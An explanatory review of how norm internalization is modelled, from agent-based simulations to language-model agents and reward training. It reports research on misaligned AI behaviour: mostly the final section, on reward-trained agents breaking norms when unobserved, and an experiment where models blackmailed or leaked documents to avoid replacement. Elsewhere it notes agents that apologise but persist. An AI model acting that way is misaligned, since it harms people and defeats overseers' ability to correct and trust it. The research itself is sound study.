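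Averages can also make sudden changes look gradual. If personal norms fall by eight points on average, everyone may have moved by eight points, or one person in ten may have moved by eighty. In the Spanish game with messages, some people followed the recommendation at first, then switched to much higher extraction when they realised that others were ignoring it, and their personal norms jumped too. The average personal norm took 16.2 days to cover half the distance to its final value with these people in the data, but only 1.7 days without them. Much of the apparent slow learning in that group therefore came from a minority who changed their minds abruptly at different times.

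## How much can simpler models without a detailed mind explain?

Many models of internalization give their agents no normative beliefs or memory for norms. They represent internalization as a rule for how far an agent looks around, a penalty for breaking the norm, a gene or a weight. These simpler models describe each agent in less detail than EMIL-I-A does, but they are easier to analyse, and several address questions that the richer designs leave open, such as why a capacity to internalize norms would evolve.

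### Thinking less as a norm settles

Epstein (1999), in *Learning To Be Thoughtless*, measures thought by how many neighbours an agent consults. In the simulation, 190 agents stand in a ring, and each drives on the left or the right. An agent with search radius *r* looks at *r* agents on either side and works out *F*(*r*), the share of them who drive on the right. It then adjusts its radius:

- If *F*(*r* + 1) differs from *F*(*r*) by more than 0.05, looking further changes the answer, so the agent increases *r* by 1.
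- Otherwise, if *F*(*r* − 1) is within 0.05 of *F*(*r*), looking less far gives the same answer, so the agent reduces *r* by 1.
- If neither applies, *r* stays the same.

Finally, the agent adopts whichever side most agents within its new radius use.

When everyone drove on the left from the start, the agents' search radii, which began anywhere between 1 and 50, all shrank to 1. When the agents started on random sides, the ring soon settled into alternating blocks of left and right. Agents deep inside a block consulted only their immediate neighbours, while those near a border looked further. For example, a left-driving agent with one other left-driver between it and the border finds that 0%, 25%, 33% and 37.5% of its neighbours drive on the right at radii of 1, 2, 3 and 4. It stops widening its search at 3 because the next step would change the share by only about four percentage points.

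In another run, Epstein made every agent choose at random for ten rounds and then let the ring settle again. New blocks formed, and agents that had driven on the left now drove on the right, in both cases without thinking. Epstein compares this to smoking on aeroplanes, which people once did as unthinkingly as they now avoid it.

An agent in this model searches further only when more evidence would change its answer, not whenever it is unsure. Epstein found that complete randomness does not produce the widest searches, probably because of the 0.05 tolerance. If an agent sees an even split at radius 9, two more neighbours can shift the share by at most 0.05, so it stops widening its search even though it can't tell which side is normal.

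The model also contains no norm in the sense used here, because the agents only match each other and none believes that anyone *must* drive on the left. The agents never become independent of others, since even one with a radius of 1 checks two neighbours and switches sides if both of them do. The simulation shows how deliberation can decline as behaviour becomes uniform, but it leaves out the change of motive.

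### A cost for breaking the norm

Axelrod's *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) adds enforcement. In its norms game, a player who breaks the norm gains 3 units and costs every other player 1. Anyone who sees the violation can punish it, which costs the violator 9 and the punisher 2. If the violator faces a single possible punisher, who acts with probability *q*, breaking the norm is worth

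3 − 9*q*

and pays off if *q* is below a third.

Axelrod treats internalization as psychological pain that reduces the gain of 3 from violating the norm. If the pain is worth 2 units, the player expects to gain from a violation only if *q* is below a ninth, so a partly internalized norm still needs enforcement, though less of it. If the pain is worth 4, the player complies even with no chance of being seen. The subtraction is the same whether the motive is guilt, disgust or respect for the rule, so the model gives no basis for deciding whether someone who complies to avoid guilt has internalized the norm.

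Axelrod also looks for internalization in the punisher's payoff. Someone who enjoys telling people off may gain from punishing, despite losing 2 points to do it. The model treats the pain of violating a norm and the pleasure of enforcing it as separate numbers, so a player could have one without the other. Castelfranchi derives both from a single goal, that everyone covered by the norm should comply. An experiment could compare these views by checking whether the people who comply unobserved are also the ones who punish others at a loss to themselves.

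*The whip and the Bible* (Dutta, 2021) combines this kind of utility loss with organized punishment. Each person has some probability of being an "acolyte", who loses utility by failing to do a social duty. The group can also punish people, but it sees only an unreliable signal of what each person did.

### How a capacity to internalize could evolve

Axelrod's psychological pain has to come from somewhere. Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, supposes that one variant of a gene allows people to internalize norms from their parents and from the rest of society. Carrying the variant reduces a person's fitness, meaning their expected number of surviving children, by a fraction *u*. Following a useful norm, such as good hygiene, multiplies fitness by 1 + *t*. Gintis assumes that the benefit exceeds the cost:

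(1 + *t*)(1 − *u*) > 1

Under this condition, the capacity appears to be stable once everyone has it, but it may fail to spread when it is rare. The first person with both the variant and the norm will probably have children with someone who has neither. Each child then has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the variant and, if it does, a one-in-two chance of taking up the norm, so only a quarter of the children end up with both. Since a couple in a stable population has two surviving children on average, the capacity spreads only if the product above exceeds 2.

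In Gintis's simulations, *t* was 0.3 and *u* was 0.05, which gives only 1.235, so the capacity needed some other advantage. Gintis suggests that carriers might tend to choose each other as partners, parents might pass on the norm more often than its absence, or the variant might be useful for something else.

A person who can internalize useful norms can also internalize costly ones, which "hitchhike" on the same capacity. Suppose that an altruistic norm reduces fitness by a fraction *s*, and that when everyone else follows it, a fraction *γ* of those who did not learn it at home pick it up from society. In a population of altruists, the number of non-altruists is then multiplied in each generation by

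(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *s*)

With *s* at 0.05 and *γ* at 0.3, this is 0.74, so non-altruists decline by about a quarter per generation. Altruism survives if society teaches it faster than selection removes it, that is, if *γ* is greater than *s*.

This condition does not include the benefit to others, so a norm that harms the whole group could spread in the same way. Gintis attributes the prevalence of helpful norms to differences in how fast groups grow. In a simulation, each of 256 groups had its own costly norm, which could help or harm its members. The share of people following these norms rose from 10% to more than 85%, and no group with a harmful norm survived. Harmful norms do last in real societies, so selection between societies must be weaker or slower than in the simulation.

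Gintis argues that people would not do better by following hygiene norms only when it suited them, because they pursue what they want, which may not increase their fitness. When culture changes quickly, inherited wants become outdated, and internalized norms can update them much faster than genes can. People who can't internalize norms could copy those who wash, but they don't want to.

### Internalization as a weight

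In Gintis's model, a person either has the capacity or lacks it. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, allow degrees. Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, build on the same utility function, which for a single norm is

*u*(*x*) = (1 − *η*)*π*(*x*) + *ηvx*

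Here *x* is 1 if the agent follows the norm and 0 if not, *π*(*x*) is the material payoff it expects, and *v* is the value of following the norm. The weight *η* measures internalization, from 0 (the agent cares only about its payoff) to 1 (it cares only about the norm).

Suppose that a burger is worth 4 to the student in the meat-free house, avoiding meat is worth 0 in itself, and *v* is 6. Without a fine, the student avoids the burger if 6*η* is greater than 4(1 − *η*), which means *η* must be above 0.4. If the student expects to lose 3 for a lapse, the burger is worth only 1, and *η* only has to be above about 0.14. A fine can therefore change the decision of someone whose respect for the rule is too weak to stop them on its own.

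Gavrilets and Richerson used this kind of function to study how the weight evolves. Agents could contribute to a group project and punish free riders, who shared the benefits without contributing. At first, norms had almost no influence on the agents. Internalization evolved under a wide range of conditions, but much more easily when the group's norm promoted punishing free riders. Norms that promoted only contributing were not effective. Most agents usually ended up with intermediate weights, though some populations included a few "oversocialized" agents who made extreme sacrifices and "undersocialized" ones who ignored norms completely.

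A calculation by Gintis suggests why a norm of punishing works better. Suppose half the group punishes, 5% free-ride, and the punishers together make each free rider lose as much as a contribution costs. If punishing costs as much as the harm it does, each punisher pays

0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1

or a tenth of the cost of contributing. A small weight on the norm is enough to make someone pay that. Once enough people punish, even agents with a weight of zero have a reason to contribute.

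Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, repeated the simulation with 121 combinations of values for contributing and punishing. Where cooperation evolved, more than 80% of agents contributed, although the average weight was only between 0.2 and 0.4. Setting the value of contributing too high reduced cooperation. When the norm valued contributing at 1.0 and punishing at 0.5, about 3% of agents contributed, probably because the first internalizers contributed regardless of what others did, so free riders in their groups did better and had more descendants.

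Kido and Takezawa also gave agents a separate weight for doing what most others do. This weight stayed very small if it started near zero. If its average started at about 0.3, on the assumption that conformity had already evolved for other purposes, it could support cooperation too.

One factor in EMIL-I-A plays no part in Lozano and colleagues' simulations. Their agents pay a fitness cost for working out the best payoff and another for internalizing the norm, but both costs are 0.1:

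0.1(1 − *η*) + 0.1*η* = 0.1

The total is the same for every agent, so internalization cannot gain an advantage by saving calculation. Inequality did matter. Agents fought over shares of the common product, and previous winners usually won again. When differences in rank could grow without limit, about half the agents contributed and there was very little internalization. Limiting these differences greatly increased both contribution and internalization.

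### When half of all actions go unseen

Peer punishment works only if peers notice the violation. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, examine what internalization adds when half of all actions go unobserved. Their agents decide whether to pay a cost *c* to benefit the group, and those caught defecting receive no share of the benefits. An agent cooperates if

*pB* ≥ (1 − *k*)*c*

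where *p* is its chance of being observed and *B* is the value of a share. The left side is the expected loss from defecting. The propensity *k* determines how much the agent's own cost counts: at 0 the agent simply compares costs, and at 1 it always cooperates.

In each round, an agent knows its chance of being observed, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With *c* at 1 and *B* at 1.25, an agent with *k* = 0 cooperates only if that chance is at least 80%, which happens in a fifth of rounds. An agent with *k* = 0.5 cooperates in three-fifths of rounds.

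Internalizers gradually raise *k* towards 1 while most of their group cooperates, and otherwise lower it towards 0. Some of the other agents adjust *k* based on what has worked well, and the rest never change it. Internalizers made up 2% of the population at the start. The comparison runs used unconditional cooperators instead.

Internalizers made the most difference when cooperation was possible but hard to maintain, with benefits about 3 to 3.5 times the cost. In most of these conditions, they at least doubled the amount of cooperation beyond what random errors would produce. Where they helped most, they made up only about 10% of the population on average, and the other agents accounted for most of the increase.

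The others cooperated more because the internalizers' contributions increased what an agent lost if caught. If *B* rises from 1.25 to 2.5, an agent that has internalized nothing (*k* = 0) cooperates in three-fifths of rounds instead of one-fifth. Its contributions then raise *B* further. This explains how so few internalizers can have such a large effect. Preserving cooperation in EMIL-I-A's prisoner's dilemma took many more internalizers, but enforcement there had stopped completely.

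The title refers to three effects:

- Internalizers polarize groups. Because they follow the majority, groups with many internalizers tend towards very high or very low cooperation, and the cooperative groups outcompete the others.
- They catalyse recovery. When cooperation is low everywhere, their groups vary more, so one of them is more likely to become cooperative and spread. In a version of the model with groups on a map, slumps of more than 3,000 rounds took up 33% of all time in slumps without internalizers, but only 3% with them. The effect was much weaker in a version without a map.
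- They stabilize cooperation. In the version without a map, mostly cooperative groups stayed that way 96% of the time if more than a fifth of their members were internalizers, and 76% of the time otherwise.

Internalizers remain a minority because they cooperate even when nobody can see them. In a cooperative group, they make sacrifices that others avoid, so they leave fewer descendants. When cooperation is rare, they behave like everyone else and have no such disadvantage, so their numbers can recover.

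Two assumptions make it easier for internalizers to survive. Punishers lose nothing by punishing, whereas in Kido and Takezawa's model they do, which may be one reason why conformity did not evolve from near zero there. And 1% of offspring received a randomly chosen way of learning, so internalizers could never disappear permanently. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a few internalizers can help than that internalization would last without these assumptions. The internalizers also follow whatever most people *do*, so they would abandon a norm that everyone endorsed but few obeyed.

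### A separate term for each motive

A single weight groups together motives that can point in different directions. Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee (2024), in *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change*, separate them:

*u* = *π* − *A*₁(*x* − *y*)² − *A*₂(*x* − *d*)² − *A*₃(*x* − *e*)² − *A*₄(*x* − *G*)²

The action is *x*, and *π* is again the material payoff. The other terms penalize departures from the person's own norm (*y*), what they think their peers approve of (*d*), what they expect their peers to do (*e*), and what an authority prescribes (*G*). *A*₁ to *A*₄ weight these penalties. This function is the basis for the weighted average that Gavrilets used to describe actions in social dilemmas.

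Suppose four students would each most enjoy eating six meat meals a week, so their material payoff from eating *x* meat meals is −(*x* − 6)². Their own norms, their housemates' views, their housemates' behaviour and their doctor's advice all favour zero. Each student gives a weight of 2 to a different one of these standards and ignores the rest. All four then choose two meat meals a week, but they would respond differently to changes in their surroundings.

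| What the student cares about | At home | Housemates start eating meat but still disapprove of it | Staying with friends who eat meat and approve of it | At home, after the doctor recommends six meat meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal norm | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Peers' approval | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Peers' behaviour | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| The doctor's authority | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Only the first student's restraint survives all three changes, so *A*₁ is the closest match to internalization. But Alger and colleagues assume that a person's weights stay constant, while norms and beliefs change with new information. Under this assumption, a student can internalize the house rule by coming to think that the right number of meat meals is zero, but not by starting to care more about their own norm, so a student with *A*₁ = 0 can never internalize any norm.

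The personal norm doesn't have to come from the group either. Alger and colleagues argue that evolution would have favoured people who ask what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Their answer may match the local norm or give them a reason to reject it.

### What one weight can and cannot tell apart

A researcher can use the single weight *η* to distinguish a student who avoids burgers only because of the fine from one who still avoids them without it. Telling the three levels of internalization apart with this weight is much harder. When no fine is possible, one student might avoid burgers because she respects the rule, another because she has come to dislike meat, and a third because she walks to the vegetarian counter out of routine. The researcher could fit all three students' choices with the same weight of 0.5.

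If the house repeals the rule, the first student should return to burgers and the other two should not. The function predicts that nobody returns if the researcher keeps *v* at 6, and that everybody does if *v* drops to 0. The researcher could instead represent the second student's dislike in the payoff, by changing the value of a burger from 4 to −2. The function then correctly predicts that this student won't return, even with a weight of zero. But the student at EMIL-I-A's *deeper* level then has the same weight as someone who has internalized nothing, and the function does not explain how the norm produced the dislike.

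The utility function also has trouble with habits. Suppose a doctor's advice to eat meat makes the burger worth 14. At a weight of 0.5, the burger scores 7 and avoiding it scores 3, so the function predicts that all three students eat the burger. But the third student may agree with the doctor and still go to the vegetarian counter out of habit. An agent that always chooses the option with the highest utility cannot make this mistake. A modeller can add random errors, but errors caused by habit consistently favour the routine choice.

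*How we learn social norms* proposes that people might store an internalized norm as a personal value, as what the majority does, or as a default for uncertain situations. The weight in Gavrilets and Richerson's model fits the first form, the majority rule of Odouard and colleagues fits the second, and Epstein's shrinking search comes closest to the third. None of these models represents all three forms, so they do not explain how a norm might change from one form to another.

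The weight has one advantage over EMIL-I-A's fixed list of emergencies. A driver with an intermediate *η* respects red lights but will cross one if an injured passenger makes the payoff large enough.

### Is a detailed mind worth the extra parts?

Lean models get their strengths from having few parts. Gintis could derive the condition *γ* > *s* on paper, which shows what would have to change for altruism to fail. Researchers can also estimate weights from people's choices, as they did in the 35-day resource game, but nobody can directly observe a salience of 1. The single-weight function needs only *η*, *v* and the payoffs, whereas EMIL-I-A's designers had to choose six cue weights, a scaling constant, a starting salience and thresholds for risk, salience and repetition.

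However, a model can be complex even when its agents have simple minds. In the version without a map, the unobserved-actions model has 15 settings, including group size, migration and the chance of conflict between groups. Odouard and colleagues built two very different versions because small changes to such simulations can alter the results. The rates at which people migrated or groups disappeared in prehistory may be no easier to establish than the weight of a salience cue.

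Simpler models can also produce surprising predictions that a modeller can trace to particular terms. *Modelling social norms* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez, 2024) reviews a model by Centola and colleagues in which people may enforce a norm they privately oppose. Sincere supporters punish others only when they see a need, which disappears once everyone complies. People who comply under pressure punish others because punishment is common around them. Converting these reluctant enforcers into sincere supporters can therefore make the norm collapse, since the converts stop punishing and the remaining opponents no longer feel any pressure. EMIL-I-A's designers expect internalizers to defend a norm, but this model gives a reason they might become complacent.

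Conte, Andrighetto and colleagues object that simple models cannot explain why an agent complies with a norm or how it interrupts a routine. The first objection is strong against Epstein's model and the single weight, since neither records a reason for complying. It is weaker against the function with separate terms, which can at least distinguish conviction from fear of disapproval. But that function's personal norm, like DINO's, is only a number and does not record the belief behind it.

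The objection about routines applies to both simple and detailed models. Epstein's agents start thinking again when their neighbours' behaviour changes, so a simple model can include one kind of interruption. But they would not react to an ambulance siren, because they observe only which side others drive on. EMIL-I-A can react to a siren if sirens are on its list, but neither model explains how an agent could work out for itself that an unfamiliar event is a good reason to stop and think.

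## Do language-model agents internalize the norms of their group?

An agent built from a large language model could probably recognize an ambulance siren as a reason to cross a red light, even if no programmer had thought of sirens. A language model is a program that has learned to continue text, and the text it learned from describes sirens, red lights and many norms. A programmer can look up which belief a BDI agent's goal depends on, but nobody can do this with a language-model agent, so researchers have to infer internalization from its behaviour, as they do with people.

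An experiment shows that an agent has internalized a norm of its group only if the group changed the agent's behaviour and the change lasts once the group and its incentives are gone. Persistence alone is not enough, because a language model may behave the same way wherever it is. An agent that is polite to strangers after leaving a polite group may have been just as polite before it joined. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, use the term "emulated regularity" for behaviour that people once maintained among themselves and a model picked up from their writing.

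### Ten rounds, then strangers

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten agents play a ten-round public goods game. Each agent started with ten tokens and decided in every round what share of its wealth to put into a common pool. The program tripled the pool and divided it equally. As in the Valencia experiment, contributing helped the group but cost the contributor, since an agent got back only 0.3 tokens for each token it put in.

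The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. In some groups, one or two of the ten players were simple scripts that always contributed everything. The researchers also varied whether agents saw each other's contributions or only the average, and whether they knew when the game would end. Running each of the 36 combinations three times gave 108 games with 972 language-model agents.

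The scripts improved the trend in contributions while they were present. For DeepSeek-V3, the reference model in the analysis, contributions fell by about 3.1 percentage points per round without a script. One script almost stopped the decline, and with two, contributions rose by about 1.2 points per round. Making contributions public slowed the decline about as much as one script did.

In round 11, the transfer test, each agent played a single-round game with "9 new strangers", no scripts and no record of past contributions. It kept only its latest summary of its own beliefs and could invest up to ten tokens. Agents from groups with one or two scripts did not invest significantly more than agents from groups with none. Investment differed much more between models. DeepSeek-V3 agents invested about 4.1 tokens on average, Gemini agents remained highly generous, and GPT-4.1 agents invested very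 little. Because the Gemini agents' generosity did not depend on which group they came from, it looks more like an emulated regularity than an internalized norm.

The one exception was the GPT-4.1 agents that had played in public with two scripts, which invested about 2.1 tokens more than the separate effects of those conditions would predict. Hu and colleagues regard this as a mask that GPT-4.1 put on under scrutiny, and write that its later return to self-interest confirms this. But these were the GPT-4.1 agents that did *not* fully return to self-interest. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) offers some support for an effect of scrutiny, as it found that conformity tended to rise in four of six models when voting was public. Such an effect would explain generosity in the first ten rounds better than generosity towards strangers in the eleventh. The exception rests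 on only six games and could be due to chance, but it is the result in this experiment that looks most like internalization.

### What can one round rule out?

Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents complied strategically and internalized nothing. The transfer test is too weak to show that they internalized nothing, mainly because the agents had almost no way of carrying a norm into round 11. The first ten rounds didn't change the underlying model, so they could affect round 11 only through the summaries that agents wrote every three rounds about their recent reasoning. If a summary mostly recorded what an agent could expect from its partners, it was of no use with strangers.

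The researchers could test this by swapping summaries, so that an agent from a group without scripts starts round 11 with a summary from a group with two scripts. If it then invests more, the effect comes from the summary. They could also add an instruction to record what one *ought* to contribute, and run the transfer test for several rounds.

An agent may also stop contributing because it assumes that strangers have a different norm, even if it still respects its own group's. The transfer test can therefore detect an internalized goal but can easily miss an internalized normative goal, which depends on believing that the norm applies. A secret final round with the same partners would be a better test for a normative goal.

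The study found no significant difference, but it could have missed a real one, especially with only three games per combination. The researchers also set the models to give their most likely output every time, so repeated runs were probably more alike than games played by three groups of people would be.

Hu and colleagues also looked for internalization in the agents' written reasoning. They converted each agent's reasoning in rounds 1 and 10 into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and measured the distance between them. The average distance was 0.193 without scripts, 0.198 with one and 0.199 with two, and these differences were not significant. But this distance doesn't show whether an agent's motive changed, because an agent that first contributed for profit and later because it thought this was right could write about the same pool, tokens and partners both times.

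Hu and colleagues also counted words and found that groups with two scripts used fewer terms for risk than groups with none (0.80 against 0.83 per 100 characters) and fewer terms for self-interest (1.29 against 1.31). They think that the agents left risk assessment to the scripts. These differences are tiny, and even large ones would be ambiguous, because an EMIL-I-A agent that stops calculating costs and benefits has internalized the norm.

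Their evidence that the scripts made agents more selfish has a simpler explanation. With two scripts in the group, agents underestimated the others' contributions by an extra 5.0 points and gave 4.1 points less relative to their own estimate. Together, these leave agents 9.1 points below the average of the other nine players. But two of those nine always gave 100%. If every language-model agent gave 59%, the average of the others would be

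(2 × 100 + 7 × 59) / 9 ≈ 68

and each agent would be about 9 points below it without having become any more selfish.

### Learning a rule from penalties

The agents in this game may not have had a norm to internalize. The scripts never said that anyone ought to contribute and did nothing to those who kept their tokens. EMIL-A would not form even a candidate belief about a norm from such behaviour.

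*NormGym* tests whether agents can recognize a norm. Its 50 hidden norms are arbitrary, such as leaving only by the left door or moving only on even-numbered turns, so a model cannot know them from its training. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café, where a red X marks anyone who breaks the norm, and keeps a written guess at the rule. It then enters new episodes with its final guess and must complete its task without breaking the norm.

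Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of these episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. People succeeded in 88.0%, but this figure counts only the best of the few participants who tried each norm.

The agents' guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps it saw others break this rule 173 times without a penalty, but dropped it only after being penalized itself. An EMIL-I-A agent, by contrast, gives equal weight to penalties it receives and penalties it sees others receive. Further training raised a small model's success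 on unfamiliar norms from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from other agents.

Language-model agents can, however, pick up a visible pattern from others. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents divided resources between members of their own group and another group after seeing a scripted history. They favoured their own group if the history showed groups favouring themselves, and the other group if it showed the reverse. One model scored 5.0 for favouritism when it saw only other agents' past choices and 0.2 when it saw only its own. Copying what others do is apparently much easier for these agents than ruling out a wrong guess by observing what others do without consequences.

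*NormGym* does not test internalization, because the agent still expects penalties in the final episodes. An agent that follows the norm only to avoid penalties can get a perfect score. The researchers could repeat the episodes after telling the agent that penalties have ended, and see whether it still uses the left door.

### Norms and other people's habits

In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer discussed exam questions with two agents that shared their reasoning if its messages followed a hidden norm and otherwise replied "No response." The 48 norms included adding a tick symbol and replacing "a" with the invented word "velmish". The newcomer answered more questions correctly when it could see the others' reasoning, so it had an incentive to learn the norm.

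The newcomer mostly failed to follow the norm when it had only a memory of its last ten discussions, even if it ran on a frontier model. The researchers then added a "normative module", a step that rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it. One version edits the message to match past conversations. Another first writes down the rule, a third compares accepted and rejected messages, and a fourth estimates what the other agents believe. These modules helped considerably, but unevenly. On average, agents followed the norm 61% of the time when it required a small insertion, but only 17% of the time when it required a word an exact number of times.

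Wynn and colleagues conclude that language models need an explicit framework for reasoning about norms. Their results support a weaker claim, since the most successful module never states a rule and only matches the style of earlier conversations. The modules that do infer a rule are also told at the start that the group has a hidden convention, while the agent with only a memory is only told to try to restart the conversation if others won't engage. Giving that agent the same hint would show how much the modules themselves contribute.

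Memory may be enough for agents to adopt more familiar norms. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026), memory helped agents adopt norms from real cultures, including French and Japanese culture. These norms were probably in the models' training data. Updating the memory at every turn worked no better than updating it after each session.

The newcomers also copied habits that nobody enforced. When individual members had quirks, such as adding a star or using the word "side", the newcomers that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. One agent's written rule correctly required a lightning symbol, but it also unnecessarily required a star, "side" and "velmish". Some modules compare accepted and rejected messages to avoid this, and they reduced the copying but did not stop it.

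Copying continued even when it hurt performance. The researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Newcomers copied these too and ran out of space. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the modules, both correct answers and compliance with the norm fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but less so when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

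An agent that cannot separate a norm from a habit does not have a proper normative belief, because it does not know which of the things people do are required. *NormGym* reports a more favourable result for a stronger model. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms the model had mastered, after giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit, and the model still succeeded every time on six of them. The red X may explain part of the difference, since it marks the moment of the violation, while with "No response." the newcomer must search a whole message for the mistake.

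### Why an agent's words are weak evidence

Anagnou and Salge warn that a language-model agent may respond to a penalty by apologizing and promising to change, and then carry on as before. They therefore want researchers to measure norms by agents' actions rather than by asking them. If harsher penalties lead only to longer apologies, the agent does not act as though the penalty matters.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that ten models reported in a questionnaire with the values behind their choices in 3,000 everyday dilemmas. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for people. The choices were also answers to multiple-choice questions, so the models may behave differently again as agents.

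Public agreement is no better as evidence of internalization. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, gave 16 of 20 agents a private objection to a group norm and had the group discuss it. Depending on the model, between 64% and 94% of the objectors made only neutral or supportive statements in public. Their instructions said that they wanted to fit in and that others supported the norm, but 52% to 92% still conformed without these two statements. The private objection was itself only a line in each agent's instructions, so the experiment shows that agents' public statements can differ from their instructions, but not that they differ from what the agents believe.

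Anagnou and Salge propose three tests of behaviour:

- Do the agents in a group become more alike?
- Does the shared behaviour disappear if they can no longer reward or punish each other? If it continues, did this group ever maintain it?
- Do similar groups settle on different behaviour when researchers run the system many times?

In the public goods game, scripts that always contribute push every group in the same direction, so more cooperation doesn't necessarily mean that the group has developed a norm of its own. The third test would address this limitation. The second test resembles the transfer test but keeps the group in place and removes only the enforcement. To distinguish the three levels of internalization, researchers would also have to tell the agents that the norm no longer holds, and give them competing instructions.

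The tests also work on records of real systems. Researchers could replay a stretch of activity on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, with the agents' reactions to each other removed. Existing studies of Moltbook have conflicting findings. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on each community's norms and enforced them. Both findings could be partly right if agents adapt to the current conversation but keep little of it afterwards.

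### Norms in context and norms in weights

A language-model agent can hold a norm in its context or in its weights. The context is the text it reads before it acts, including its instructions, the recent conversation and any notes from memory. The weights are the numbers, usually fixed after training, that determine how the model responds to that text. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, make a similar distinction for people. They associate norms that people can state, such as laws, with the current context, and norms that people follow but struggle to put into words, such as how far apart to stand, with long-term memory.

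Hu and colleagues treat only a change in the weights as comparable to acquiring a value. This seems too strict, because EMIL-I-A can internalize norms even though it keeps them in a data structure that a programmer could edit as easily as a text file. The test for internalization is which beliefs the agent's compliance depends on, not where it stores them.

Suppose an AI agent orders groceries for the meat-free house. Its notes read: "No meat in this house. The housemates complain if I order it." Now suppose someone deletes the second sentence. If the agent would then order meat, it was avoiding complaints. If it would still order none, it behaves as though it has an internalized normative goal. The table shows what each kind of storage could support in principle.

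| Level | Norm in the context | Norm in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Internalized normative goal | Yes: the agent complies as long as its notes state the norm, with or without penalties | Partly: the weights can make an agent respect norms in general, but the context has to show which norms are in force |
| Internalized goal | Only if the notes give another reason to comply, such as saving money | Yes: the agent keeps complying even after learning that the norm has ended |
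| Automated compliance | Only a temporary version: the agent copies recent examples until they drop out of the context | Yes: a cue produces the action without any mention of the norm |

A norm in the context is easy to change, since the housemates can delete the line that states it. It is also easy to lose. The newcomers in *Reading the Room* remembered only ten discussions, so they would forget a norm that did not come up for a while. A norm in the weights survives an empty context, but the agent may keep following it after the group has dropped it, for example by ordering lentils when the housemates have gone back to eating meat.

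An instruction can be moved from the prompt into the weights. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that solved more problems when its prompt contained a certain phrase. After researchers wrote the phrase's effect into the weights, the model solved 59.1% of new problems without the phrase, up from 40.8%, and adding it to the prompt brought no further gain. A norm might be moved in the same way, though a phrase that improves problem-solving has no penalties or conflicting goals attached to it. Changes to the weights can also have side effects. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), one method of updating the weights left agents with fewer unfinished programming tasks but more wrong answers.

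Many agents usually share the same weights, which has no parallel in people. If one household's rule against meat entered the weights of a widely used model, every other household's agents would follow it too. To avoid this, each household would need its own copy of the model, or a small set of weight changes loaded only for that household.

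## Can training by reward produce an internalized norm?

Developers put norms into a model's weights by training, and much of that training uses rewards. In this method, called reinforcement learning, the model carries out a task, a grader (a person or a program) scores the result, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. As with the student whose house collects five pounds for every lapse, the question is whether the agent has come to follow the norm or only to avoid the penalty.

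### Norms as prices

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that training by reward cannot instil norms. Their example is an agent that negotiates a deal by email and must never disclose the private messages it handles. The argument has seven premises:

- Channel: training affects whether the agent complies only through the reward for behaviour that the grader scores.
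- Price: a reward can represent the norm only as a cost of disclosing, which the agent weighs against the gain. If the deal is worth more than the cost, the agent discloses.
- Detection: training charges this cost only when the grader notices a violation. An agent that always complies therefore pays the same as one that complies only where a violation would be noticed, namely nothing.
- Goal pressure: training also rewards success. Where only an unnoticed violation can close the deal, the second agent earns more, so training favours it.
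- Agency: agents in real use mostly act where nobody scores them, can often tell when somebody does, and face larger gains than they did in training.
- Prohibition: for some norms, no gain to the agent's task should justify a violation.
- Warrant: relying on an agent to follow such a norm requires evidence of what it does unnoticed, and no current method provides this.

For these norms, Baum and colleagues want fixed software outside the model to make the forbidden actions unavailable.

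The second premise depends on a strict view of norms, in which a norm excludes certain reasons instead of outweighing them. Closing the deal is then no reason at all to disclose a secret. Other norms can still override the norm against disclosure, so the agent may pass on a message that reveals a threat to someone's safety.

*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) gave an earlier version of the argument that concentrated on detection. The point about large gains is new, and it would hold even if every violation were detected. Baum and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, who put 16 models in simulated companies where blackmail or leaking documents was the only way to avoid replacement or reach a goal. Two of the models blackmailed someone in 96% of runs, and the models' reasoning included statements that this was wrong. Because the set-up left no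 legitimate alternative, the experiment does not show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

### Norms as written principles

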